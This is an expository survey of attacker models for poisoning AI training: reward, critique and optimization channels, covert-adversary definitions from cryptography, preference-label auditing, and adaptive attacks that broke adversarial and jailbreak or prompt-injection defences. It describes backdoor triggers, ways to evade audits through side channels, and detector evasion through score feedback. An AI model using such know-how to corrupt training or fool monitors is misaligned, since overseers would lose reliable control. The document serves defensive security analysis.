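# Specifying the attacker's knowledge, access and budget for attacks on AI training and feedback

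## Where AI training can be attacked, and what an attacker model states

An attack on AI training is a deliberate attempt to change what a model learns by tampering with its training process. The attacker may alter the text the model learns from, the scores it receives, the criticism those scores are based on, or the software that uses the scores to update the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). An attacker model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Security researchers also call it a threat model or an adversary model. Every claim that a training method is secure depends on an attacker model, even if it is unstated.

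### From web text to assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a base model, which its developer trains to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the pretraining data as public information from the internet (some of which the company gathers with its own web crawler), other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. People outside the company write the web pages, so they influence the model from the start.

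A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer addresses this by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to make those answers more probable. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents this and every later stage for a 106-billion-parameter model trained at Amazon. The fine-tuning set holds 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets, which the team used as released. Several of those datasets contain answers from other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1. The team screened the set for overlap with benchmark questions, which protects the test scores but is a different task from looking for text that somebody planted.

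Next, in the standard recipe, comes preference learning, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they prefer. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, set out the usual mathematics. The reward model $r$ gives a number to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends on the gap between the two numbers:

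$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $r$ until people's recorded choices come out as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant itself, which researchers at this point call the policy, $\pi$, because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sft}}\big)$$

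The objective rewards the policy for responses that $r$ scores highly and subtracts a penalty, the KL term, for moving away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{sft}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Neither formula has a term for whether the comparisons were labeled honestly. If someone flips enough of them, $r$ gives high scores to the wrong responses and the optimization trains the policy to produce them. The penalty slows good and bad changes alike. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less compute, leaves out the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons, so the flipped labels affect the policy directly.

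For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and the result can serve as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers often skip preference tuning entirely for this kind of reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Others combine the two. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose reinforcement learning stage mixes automatic checks with the verdicts of an AI judge. Chang and colleagues train in sequence. They start with reasoning and coding, which automatic checkers grade, and then move to instruction following, which an AI judge grades against a rubric. Next come three kinds of agent task, in simulated environments where the model uses tools. RLHF comes last, for open-ended quality that no program can check. They chose this order largely by how easily a model could game each reward, so that the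 model is optimized against the most gameable reward for the least time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process that developers keep repeating after release, with fresh preference data and revised reward models. Some of that data comes from customers. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the votes, had combined to cause this. The episode shows that votes can affect the weights of a widely used product, although it was not an attack. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the coding company Cursor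 turns users' responses into reward and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

### The reward, critique and optimization channels

Pretraining text and example answers teach the model directly. The later stages work through judgement, and judgement gives an attacker other ways in.

The reward channel is everything that turns behaviour into a training score: votes, preference labels, reward models and automatic checkers. Different parties control different parts of it. Users cast the votes. Hired workers supply the preference labels, and Anthropic hires them through outside data-work platforms. The developer trains the reward model on other people's labels. A checker comes from whoever built the task, who may be an employee or a vendor.

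The critique channel carries the judgements and objections, from people or AI systems, that a training score or a reviewer's decision is based on. It includes the AI judge in Amazon's instruction-following stage and OpenAI's in-house testers, some of whom felt that the April 2025 model was slightly off before the company launched it anyway. The developer normally picks the judge and writes its rubric, but the text being judged comes from the policy, and sometimes from users or web pages that the policy has quoted. When a judge's grade is used directly in training, the critique and reward channels overlap, but it still helps to treat them separately, because an attacker can corrupt a critic's verdicts without changing the scoring code.

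The optimization channel turns scores into changes to the model's weights. It includes the training code, the order of the data, the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the machines that take part. The developer's engineers run this channel, but they seldom wrote all of the code. For example, Amazon's team trained its model with Slime, an open-source package from the group that released the base model. In federated learning, many clients each send weight updates to a central server, so part of the channel belongs to outsiders by design.

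### The vocabulary of attacks

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that a backdoor attacker needs control both during training, to plant the trigger, and after release, to present it.

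A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target system, while a black-box attacker has only its inputs and outputs. Most published attackers fall somewhere in between, and sources label them differently, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what the attacker knew. For example, an attacker may be unable to see the model but able to collect data resembling its training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, would classify this attacker as black-box, because the attacker builds a substitute for the target and then transfers the attack to the real one. NIST would classify the same attacker as gray-box.

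An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST counts this as a kind of white-box knowledge, but any attacker model should list it separately, because an attacker may know exactly how a company filters its data and nothing about its model's weights, or the reverse.

### What the four parts contain

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as success. Cinà and colleagues separate attacks on a system's integrity (it misbehaves while appearing to work), its availability (it stops being useful) and privacy. They also ask whether the attacker wants failure on particular inputs or on any input at all. Experiments need a way to count successes, and the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Sanderson and colleagues count a test as a success when a prompt containing the trigger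 draws a harmful, compliant answer from the finished model, and they read the answers themselves to decide. Their attacker also wants the model to behave normally on all other prompts, which is harder to score.

An attacker model states what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and its settings, and the defences. Cinà and colleagues add whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs on which the model should fail. Some attacks depend on this knowledge, which earlier work had left implicit.

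Access is what the attacker can change or use. NIST lists control of training data, model parameters, inputs after release, and source code, as well as the ability to send queries. It also lists a restriction called label limit, under which the attacker can alter an example but not its label. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a narrower kind of access that commercial services have created, in which a customer can only upload data for fine-tuning and watch the outputs.

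The budget limits how much of that access the attacker may use. Poisoning researchers usually state it as the share of training examples that the attacker may replace, which is hard to interpret without knowing which examples are counted in the total. In the fine-tuning stage of Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the percentage refers only to the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, out of 24,500 training examples. A 2 per cent budget is therefore 90 examples, or about 0.4 per cent of the whole set. The same researchers also consider how many attackers there are, which poisoning work had mostly not addressed. In one of their scenarios, a single attacker poisons several stages with the same trigger. In the other, separate attackers work at different stages without knowing one another's data, budgets or aims.

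A weak attacker can have a precise description too. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker wants a future model to repeat certain claims or recommendations, or to work badly. The attacker does not know which pages the developer will crawl and has no access to the training code, datasets, infrastructure or weights. The only technical aid is the data-filtering tools that developers have released publicly, which the attacker can run on a draft before posting it.

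Without such details, the claim "robust to poisoning" is meaningless. Suppose a developer filters suspicious examples out of its training data, tests the filter against someone who has altered a small part of that data, and finds that it works. The developer calls the method robust to poisoning, and a customer who reads this hires an outside firm to run the same method. If the firm is the attacker, it controls the whole training procedure, including the filter, and the customer sees only a finished model that does well on a validation set. Cinà and colleagues treat both cases as poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues use "robust" more carefully. They call one training algorithm, GRPO, robust to poisoned preference data "under our centralized threat model", and a reader can check what that model assumes.

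### One assistant, three possible attackers

The developer of a hypothetical assistant retrains it every week on users' votes. An AI critic grades its answers, and the grades count towards the reward. The assistant also practises in task environments that the developer buys from a contractor. All of these arrangements have counterparts in current practice. Cursor's cycle is far shorter than a week, and Amazon's team uses an AI judge. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, call task environments central to how leading laboratories train their models, and cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The suppliers are also consolidating. Riley (2026) reported one such purchase in July, in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

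An anonymous voter might attack this assistant from outside. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes such an attacker, who chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model always supplies the response. This limits the voter because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response that the model never produces. The voter must first prompt the model into giving the wanted answer, then reward it. The voter knows nothing about the training code. The budget is the number of accounts and votes the voter controls, compared with all the honest votes that week.

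The contractor is a partial insider. It writes the tasks and the checkers that decide whether the assistant has succeeded, so it controls part of the reward channel and knows that part better than the developer does. It may know little about the rest of the training mix. Its budget is the share of training that runs in its environments, minus whatever the developer would notice on inspection.

An engineer at the developer can reach all three channels. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, observe that the researchers and engineers who work directly on training have access to the pipelines, the data and the weights, and draw less attention than an executive would. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular that someone could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real checkpoint. The number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of this attacker's budget, because the main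 constraint is the risk of getting caught.

A defence that would hold against the voter might be useless against the engineer, and one strong enough for the engineer might cost more than the assistant earns. The developer has to decide whether to plan for the strongest conceivable attacker, the most likely one, or every attacker who stays within a formally stated limit, and researchers disagree about how to decide. NIST justifies white-box analysis as a test against worst-case adversaries, but it calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to any user. It also notes that researchers can prove cryptographic schemes secure under stated conditions, while the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic proofs of that kind.

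## Cryptographers fix the attacker's limits and defend against everyone within them

Cryptographers would tell this developer to plan for every attacker within stated limits. They specify how much computing an attacker can do and which parts of the system the attacker can reach, then try to prove that no attacker within those limits can succeed, whatever they do. The strongest argument for this approach, made in Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), is that the attacker moves second. The attacker studies the finished system and tries something the designer probably did not expect, often after pushing the system into a state it seldom reaches in ordinary use. Goldreich concludes that a designer should assume nothing about the attacker's strategy and can justify assumptions only about "the computational abilities of the adversary".

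Suppose the developer tests a label filter against someone who flips preference labels at random, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the flips. An attacker who knows this can flip only the labels on questions about one drug company, and the 95 per cent figure does not apply to that attack. A cryptographer would want a result showing that an attacker who controls at most 1 per cent of the labels cannot change the assistant's behaviour by more than a stated amount, whatever labels they choose.

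Kerckhoffs's principle settles most of what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, and an army can replace a key much faster than a cipher. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, use similar reasoning to reject a definition of cheating that relies on statistical checks of message traffic. If the checks were part of the protocol (the agreed sequence of messages), attackers would know them and might evade them.

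For a training pipeline, the principle means assuming that every attacker has read the filtering code, the AI critic's rubric and the audit policy, and is therefore adaptive. The developer still needs a secret, preferably a small one that is easy to replace. The random choice of which labels to audit would work, if the developer makes it after the labels arrive.

### Time, queries and the chance of success

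An attacker with unlimited time could simply try every key, so most cryptographic guarantees limit computation. Theorists usually consider attackers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, a limit that alignment researchers have borrowed for dishonest AI debaters. They then prove that the chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer. This does not tell an engineer whether a particular key is long enough. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, complains that practitioners "need numbers" and describes the alternative that he and Phillip Rogaway developed, concrete security. A concrete guarantee has this form:

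$$\Pr[A \text{ succeeds}] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attacker } A \text{ with running time} \le t \text{ and at most } q \text{ queries}$$

A query is one permitted use of the system, such as asking it to encrypt a message. If the attacker must tell which of two messages somebody encrypted, a random guess is right half the time, so the bound becomes $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$.

Bellare's main example is a message authentication code, a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect tampering. One common design, CBC MAC, builds the tag from a block cipher, which scrambles text in blocks of $l$ bits. An attacker who has seen $q$ correctly tagged messages of $n$ blocks each can forge a new tag with probability at most

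$$\delta + \frac{3q^2n^2 + 1}{2^l}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function with comparable effort. Take 64-bit blocks, as in the older cipher DES, and messages of 16 blocks. After about a million messages the second term is roughly 1 in 22,000. After 17 million it is 1.2 per cent, and after 134 million it is 75 per cent, which is hardly a guarantee at all. The user can therefore work out when to change the key. Bellare sets this beside a known attack that needs about $2^{l/2}$ messages, or 4.3 billion for DES. The proof limits what any attacker can do and the attack shows what one attacker can do, so only the range between them is in doubt. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, derived matching bounds and attacks for common methods of encryption.

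Cryptographers use reductions to prove claims about every strategy an attacker might use. If somebody had a program that broke the protocol, the proof shows how to build a wrapper that would turn it into a program that solves a problem experts believe to be infeasible, such as inverting the RSA function with a large key. If the experts are right, the first program can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how that program works, so it covers strategies the designer didn't imagine.

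The proof guarantees less if the wrapper is slow. Damgård, in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography*, describes a reduction that turns an attack taking time $T$ into a solution of the hard problem taking time $f(T)$. If the hard problem needs $2^{80}$ steps and $f(T)$ is about $T$, an attack also needs about $2^{80}$ steps. If $f(T) = T^2$, the proof guarantees only $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, cite an analysis of a well-known proof for lattice-based encryption in which the wrapper multiplies the attack's running time by $2^{504}$. No computer could run that many steps, so the proof gives no practical assurance at those key sizes.

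### Access as a list of permitted queries

Cryptographers describe access by listing the queries that an attacker may make. The weakest attacker on an encryption scheme only sees encrypted messages go by. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can also submit messages and receive their encryptions. This is always possible with public-key encryption, because anyone can use the public key. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can submit encrypted texts and receive their decryptions, for any text except the one that the attacker is trying to read. An adaptive version lets the attacker choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. (This is a different use of "adaptive" from the one in machine learning, where it refers to knowing the defence.)

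Small details in the list of what an attacker can do can determine whether a scheme is secure. Koblitz and Menezes describe a gap that Joux, Martinet and Valette found in the standard definitions of chosen-plaintext security. In those definitions, the attacker submits a whole message and then receives the whole encryption. But some smart cards encrypt one block at a time and return each block immediately, so an attacker can choose the second block after seeing the encryption of the first. Several schemes that met the standard definitions were insecure against this attacker.

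The same method would work for the weekly-trained assistant. The anonymous voter's query is a prompt and a vote on the response, and $q$ is the number of votes. Someone who can also send draft answers to the AI critic and read its grades can make a second kind of query, so a guarantee that covers only votes would not apply to them.

### Semi-honest, malicious and covert participants

Definitions based on queries suit an attacker outside the system. For attackers who take part in it, cryptographers use definitions from secure multiparty computation, in which several parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from their private inputs. In a lecture, Lindell (2011) uses the example of a sealed-bid auction. A dishonest bidder may want to read the other bids, win without the highest bid, always bid slightly more than everyone else, or stop the auction when losing.

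A semi-honest participant follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn as much as possible from the messages it receives. A malicious participant may do anything. A covert participant may also do anything, but wants to avoid getting caught. With preference labels, a semi-honest labeller labels honestly but reads the users' conversations for private information. A malicious labeller falsifies labels without caring about the consequences, and a covert labeller falsifies them but wants to keep the job.

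Lindell treats the attacker's computing power and how it gains control of participants as separate choices. Under static corruption, the attacker picks which participants to control before the protocol starts. Under adaptive corruption, the attacker watches the protocol run before choosing, for instance by finding out which labeller receives the medical questions and then bribing that person. Aumann and Lindell defined covert security only for static corruption, and Nargis and Hasan's *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* extends it to adaptive corruption.

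### The "cheat" instruction

Aumann and Lindell wanted a middle course because semi-honest security is too weak for many uses and malicious security was very expensive when they wrote. They thought that covert attackers were common in business, finance, politics and diplomacy, where cheating may be tempting but exposure would cost a company or government its reputation. (They also mention the election of a country-club president.)

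Their paper considers two definitions that fail. The first defines an attacker as covert if no efficient test could distinguish the attacker's messages from an honest participant's, and requires security only against covert attackers. But suppose an honest participant sends a random bit and the attacker sends 1 twice as often as 0. The difference shows up over many runs, yet nobody can accuse the attacker over a single 1. The definition also gives no protection against an attacker who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of exposure, because that attacker no longer counts as covert.

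The second attempt requires the protocol itself to catch any cheating attacker with probability at least $\varepsilon$. (This is how covert security uses $\varepsilon$. In concrete security it is the attacker's chance of success.) If $\varepsilon$ is one half, no protocol can meet this requirement against an attacker who cheats in only 1 per cent of runs, because catching that attacker half the time would require accusing an honest participant. So the probability of detection has to depend on the probability of cheating.

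The definition Aumann and Lindell choose starts from an imaginary ideal world. All participants send their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, who computes the result and sends each of them their share of it. A dishonest participant can only lie about their own input or stop the computation early. Under the standard definition, a real protocol is secure against malicious attackers if they can achieve nothing in it that they couldn't also achieve in the ideal world.

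Aumann and Lindell then let a dishonest participant send the trusted party the instruction "cheat" in place of an input. The trusted party gives the cheater everyone else's inputs and tosses a biased coin. With probability $\varepsilon$, called the deterrence factor, it tells all the honest participants who cheated. Otherwise, it doesn't report the cheating and lets the cheater choose the honest participants' results. A real protocol is secure with deterrence $\varepsilon$ if an attacker can do no more in it than in this modified ideal world. The definition covers all attackers within the computing limit, whether or not they fear exposure. Users of the protocol must judge whether $\varepsilon$ is high enough to deter the people they deal with.

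Three further requirements matter for auditing labels. The protocol must practically never accuse an honest participant, or a real cheat could blame a technical fault. All honest participants must name the same culprit, because otherwise they can't punish anyone. In the strongest version of the definition, a cheat whom the trusted party exposes learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest.

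Their protocols reach a given $\varepsilon$ by spot-checking. One participant prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens and inspects all but one, chosen at random, then uses the remaining copy. A participant who tampers with one copy escapes detection only if that copy stays unopened. In the first version of the paper, Aumann and Lindell get $\varepsilon = 1/2$ from two copies and $9/10$ from ten. Comparable protection against malicious attackers required much more resources at the time. The bandwidth of one such protocol grew with a security parameter that had to be at least 680.

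Later work added public verifiability, which gives a participant who detects cheating a certificate that can convince an outsider, such as a judge, without revealing the participant's private input. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent person. If cheats fear a lawsuit more than a private accusation, a lower $\varepsilon$ may be enough, which makes the protocol more efficient.

A rational attacker cheats whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If undetected cheating gains the attacker $G$, and detected cheating gains nothing and loses $L$, the attacker cheats when $(1-\varepsilon)G > \varepsilon L$. A defender can use this to calculate how high $\varepsilon$ must be, but needs an estimate of what the attacker stands to gain. A defender who follows Goldreich's argument would not trust such an estimate.

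### Auditing preference labels

Suppose the developer of the weekly-trained assistant also pays people to label preferences, and audits each label independently with probability 5 per cent. The chance of catching a labeller who falsifies $k$ labels is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

provided that the auditor recognizes every false label. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, 0.025 replaces 0.05.

| False labels | Chance of detection if the auditor recognizes all of them | If the auditor recognizes half |
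|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92% |

The deterrence factor therefore depends on how many false labels the attack needs. It is about 0.4 for an attack that needs 10 and 0.994 for one that needs 100. If the only penalty for detection were losing $2,000 in future work, a rational labeller would falsify 10 labels for a bribe of about $1,350, but would want about $336,000 to falsify 100.

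All of this depends on the auditor recognizing a false label, which is difficult when the label records an opinion. Suppose an honest labeller judges 1,000 pairs of responses, the developer audits 50 of them, and the auditor disagrees with 20 per cent of honest judgements. The auditor will then dispute about 10 labels, give or take 3. If the labeller falsifies 100 of the 1,000 and the auditor disputes every false label in the sample, the expected number of disputes rises only to 14. The developer can't dismiss people over such a difference without also dismissing many honest labellers, so the 99.4 per cent figure no longer holds. A careful cheat would be even harder to catch if they falsified close calls. Audits work much better on labels with a checkable answer, such as whether a response gives the correct dose of a drug.

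Identities also have to persist. A labeller who submits 10 false labels from each of 10 accounts will probably lose about four accounts and keep some 60 false labels. If the labeller instead submits one false label from each of 100 accounts, about 95 of the labels survive. The developer might notice false labels from several accounts, but that helps only if it can connect the accounts to one person.

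Finally, the penalty must matter to the attacker. A contractor that sells task environments to several AI companies has a lot to lose, and resembles the firms that Aumann and Lindell had in mind. An engineer risks a career and perhaps prosecution. An anonymous voter who can open a free account after each ban risks almost nothing, so even a deterrence factor of 0.99 might not deter them. The timing of the audit also matters, because a developer that audits labels after training on them may catch the labeller and still have a poisoned model. Auditing before training comes closer to the strong version of the definition, although false labels outside the audited sample can still get through.

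### Bleichenbacher's attack

Someone could object that defending against every permitted query wastes effort on attackers who don't exist. For years people said this about chosen-ciphertext attacks. The definition lets the attacker have nearly anything decrypted on request, and few real systems offer such a service. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* notes that researchers generally viewed such active attackers as "theoretical issues".

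In 1998 Bleichenbacher showed, in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, that an attacker could succeed with much less than the definition allowed. The target was PKCS #1, a standard format for messages encrypted with RSA, which secure websites used to exchange keys. The attacker knew the public key, the format and the encrypted message, all of which an eavesdropper could obtain. The attacker also needed access to a server that returned an error when a decrypted message had the wrong format, so that each reply revealed one bit of information, whether the format was right. Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million queries would be enough with a 1,024-bit key, and in tests the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million. The attacker could then read the message without learning the private key. Hal Finney checked how three web servers handled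 such errors and found that two revealed the information the attack needed.

The publishers of the standard replaced the format with OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway had designed earlier. OAEP's proof treats one component as a perfectly random function, which no real component is. Bellare reports that the proof nevertheless ruled out Bleichenbacher's attack, although he and Rogaway had not thought of that attack when they wrote it. This is the best evidence for the cryptographers' approach, because a definition that looked unrealistic protected people from an attack nobody had foreseen. Damgård adds that any proof relating the old format to RSA would have excluded the attack, even one with a slow wrapper. Bleichenbacher got around RSA without inverting it, and a reduction shows that no attack can do that.

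Koblitz and Menezes relate that in 2001 Manger attacked the new format, OAEP, by using the timing of rejections or the wording of error messages, which the proof had left out.

### Attacks outside the model

Koblitz and Menezes regard this as a recurring pattern. Their longest example is the encryption of web traffic. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that the method in use was secure and said that current implementations were safe. His model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later other researchers recovered parts of messages by observing how servers reacted to bad padding. The designers revised the protocol in 2006, and in 2011 another team proved the revised version secure, provided that an attacker could not tell different kinds of error apart. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson found that an attacker could do so from a small difference in timing.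 The 2018 version of the protocol dropped that mode of encryption.

In 2009 Lindell, who had helped define covert security, published what he called a rigorous proof that one way of pairing two Bluetooth devices was secure. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then check that nobody has altered them. Lindell's proof assumed that the check covered both coordinates, but in real devices it covered only one. Nine years later Biham and Neumann altered the other coordinate, and in a quarter of attempts both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

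Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs make designers precise and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. But they oppose the phrase "provable security", which customers may take as a promise about the product, and the neglect of ordinary attempts to break systems. They also recommend safety margins, meaning checks that the proof does not require but that might stop an attack outside the model.

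Goldreich, answering an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes, denies that intuition can fill the gap. He argues that the designer's intuition is of little use because the attacker's is the one that matters, and that a vague statement of security goals invites an attack on whatever it left vague. Damgård responds more mildly, accepting that every proof holds only within a model but saying that researchers can extend the model, for example to cover an attacker who measures radiation from the equipment. The best-known attempt to do this assumes that the attacker learns at most a fixed share of the secret key, such as half. Koblitz and Menezes are unconvinced and ask how anybody could check this for a real device.

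The critics are right that a proof can't guarantee that a product is secure. But in these three cases the proofs failed because the attacker had a source of information, or a way to alter a message, that the model had left out, not because the attacker found a clever strategy within the stated limits. This is a reason to describe the attacker's access more carefully, and to test the finished system as well.

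The label audit has the same weakness, because the calculation assumes that labellers cannot tell which labels the developer will check. Suppose the developer selects labels for audit when it assigns them, and the labelling site loads those pairs a little more slowly. The delay reveals only one bit per label, but Bleichenbacher's attack also needed only one bit at a time. A labeller who notices the delay can falsify only the labels that won't be checked, and the chance of detection falls from 99.4 per cent to zero.

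## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Few machine-learning defences come with a proof that covers every attack strategy, so researchers usually test a defence by attacking it. Many think the attacker in the test should be white-box and adaptive, with ample computing power, even if nobody expects to meet such an attacker.

One reason to test against the strongest attacker is Kerckhoffs's argument that secrets leak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but say that a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm, and send queries. Their white-box attacker knows everything except the outcomes of the defence's random choices, just as a labeller might know the audit rate but not which labels the developer will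 check.

They also object to capping the attacker's computing power. They don't count a defence that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They would accept a defence that takes as much computing to break as a cryptographic system, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day.

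### Bounding the worst case from both sides

The other reasons concern what a test can establish. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness by the largest change that an attacker can cause in a model's output:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{C}(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

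Here $f$ is the model and $x$ is an honest input. The constraint set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how far apart two outputs are. For an image classifier, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ might contain every copy of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 3 per cent, and $d_{\text{out}}$ might be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

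Computing $\delta^*$ exactly is infeasible for most practical models, so researchers bound it from both sides, as Bellare did for message authentication codes. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate, a proof that nothing in $\mathcal{C}(x)$ can cause more than a certain change, gives an upper bound. A failed attack proves very little, because a better one might succeed. Weak tests therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, and the lower bound is informative only if someone has tried hard to find stronger attacks.

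The same definition applies to data poisoning if $x$ is the training set and $f$ includes the whole training process. $\mathcal{C}(x)$ then contains every dataset the attacker could produce, for example by changing up to 100 examples. Searching for the worst one takes a lot of compute, because checking each candidate properly requires training a model on it.

### Seven defences with the same flaw

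Athalye and colleagues did much to persuade the field through their work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A white-box attacker usually finds them by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then altering the image step by step to raise that error.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven had what the team called obfuscated gradients. These defences processed the image in a way that left the gradient missing, random or useless, so the standard search failed to find errors that were still there. Using attacks that worked around this problem, the team broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had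 set.

One of the seven recoded the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined this with adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50 per cent, so the recoding had made the model less robust while appearing to help. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its designers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

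A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box test. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of gradient obfuscation. Other researchers began to treat the list as a conclusive test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that some defences that obfuscate gradients don't show the signs.

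Designers did start to try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Adversarial training has survived better than most defences, but according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models and its protection doesn't carry over to attackers with different limits.

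### Twelve language-model defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which a third party uses text, such as a web page, to take control of a model working for someone else. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack.

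For each defence, the team kept the original benchmark where it could and chose the attack most likely to work, drawing on automatic methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the attack success rates exceeded 90 per cent. Against two defences that reword or rearrange the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95 per cent. Against one that trains the model to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The benchmarks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

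One defence, MELON, depends partly on a hidden prompt. An automatic attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the defence secret therefore stopped some attacks, but far too few to rely on.

These attacks target finished models rather than training. But four of the twelve defences are detectors, models that judge whether a text is safe, much as an AI critic judges an assistant's answers. Automatic attacks that received the detector's confidence score succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the detectors and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. Anyone who can submit drafts to the weekly-trained assistant's critic and read the grades gets similar feedback.

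### How much corrupted data makes learning impossible

For training data, theorists worked out a worst case long before language models existed. In 1985 Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise, in which each training example is honest with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise comes from an attacker, who can make it anything at all. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the correct rule, the distribution of honest examples and the learner's internal state. They prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ in general once

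$$\eta \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For 10 per cent error, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1 per cent.

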